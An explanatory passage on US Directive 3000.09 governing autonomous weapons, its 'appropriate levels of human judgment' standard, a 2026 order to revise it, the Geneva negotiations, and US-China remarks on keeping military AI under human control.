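The main rule on autonomous weapons for American forces is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires that such weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, so the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

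The directive is stricter about what happens before a weapon is fielded. Testing must show that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions and completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy defense secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

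According to 谭's summary of the *Post*'s article, several of the directive's provisions resemble those removed in Geneva, including one on relying on human judgement to check autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The US delegation thus helped to remove from an international text some measures that its own armed forces already had to follow, which is consistent with its argument that such measures are good practice and not law. But an American administration can change the directive without asking any other government.

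In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days. The deadline fell between 30 August and 28 September, depending on the day he signed it. By late September the government had not published a new version, and the accounts of the November conference do not mention one. The revision could keep the phrase on human judgement, but the January memo that Human Rights Watch criticized gives some reason to doubt that it will.

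The timing of the Pentagon's revision may also have affected the talks. During the final week in Geneva, which began on 31 August, American diplomats were arguing about human judgement while the Pentagon was rewriting its own rule on it. They would have had an obvious reason to avoid wording that might limit the revision, although the press accounts do not report that they were told to.

Other governments have made looser commitments. Japan told the UN in May 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement. A single decision to launch would probably count as involvement, so this commitment rules out little that an army would want to do. Japan also said that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones.

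### The American and Chinese remarks in November

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

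Bessent's version applies to military decisions made with AI, so unlike the Geneva draft, it covers the use of software that proposes targets to officers, as in Iran. But "involved" is a weak requirement, because it covers both an officer who spends twenty seconds on a name and a commander who approves an area and a type of target before launch. There is no written text, and neither government has said which of these it would consider enough.
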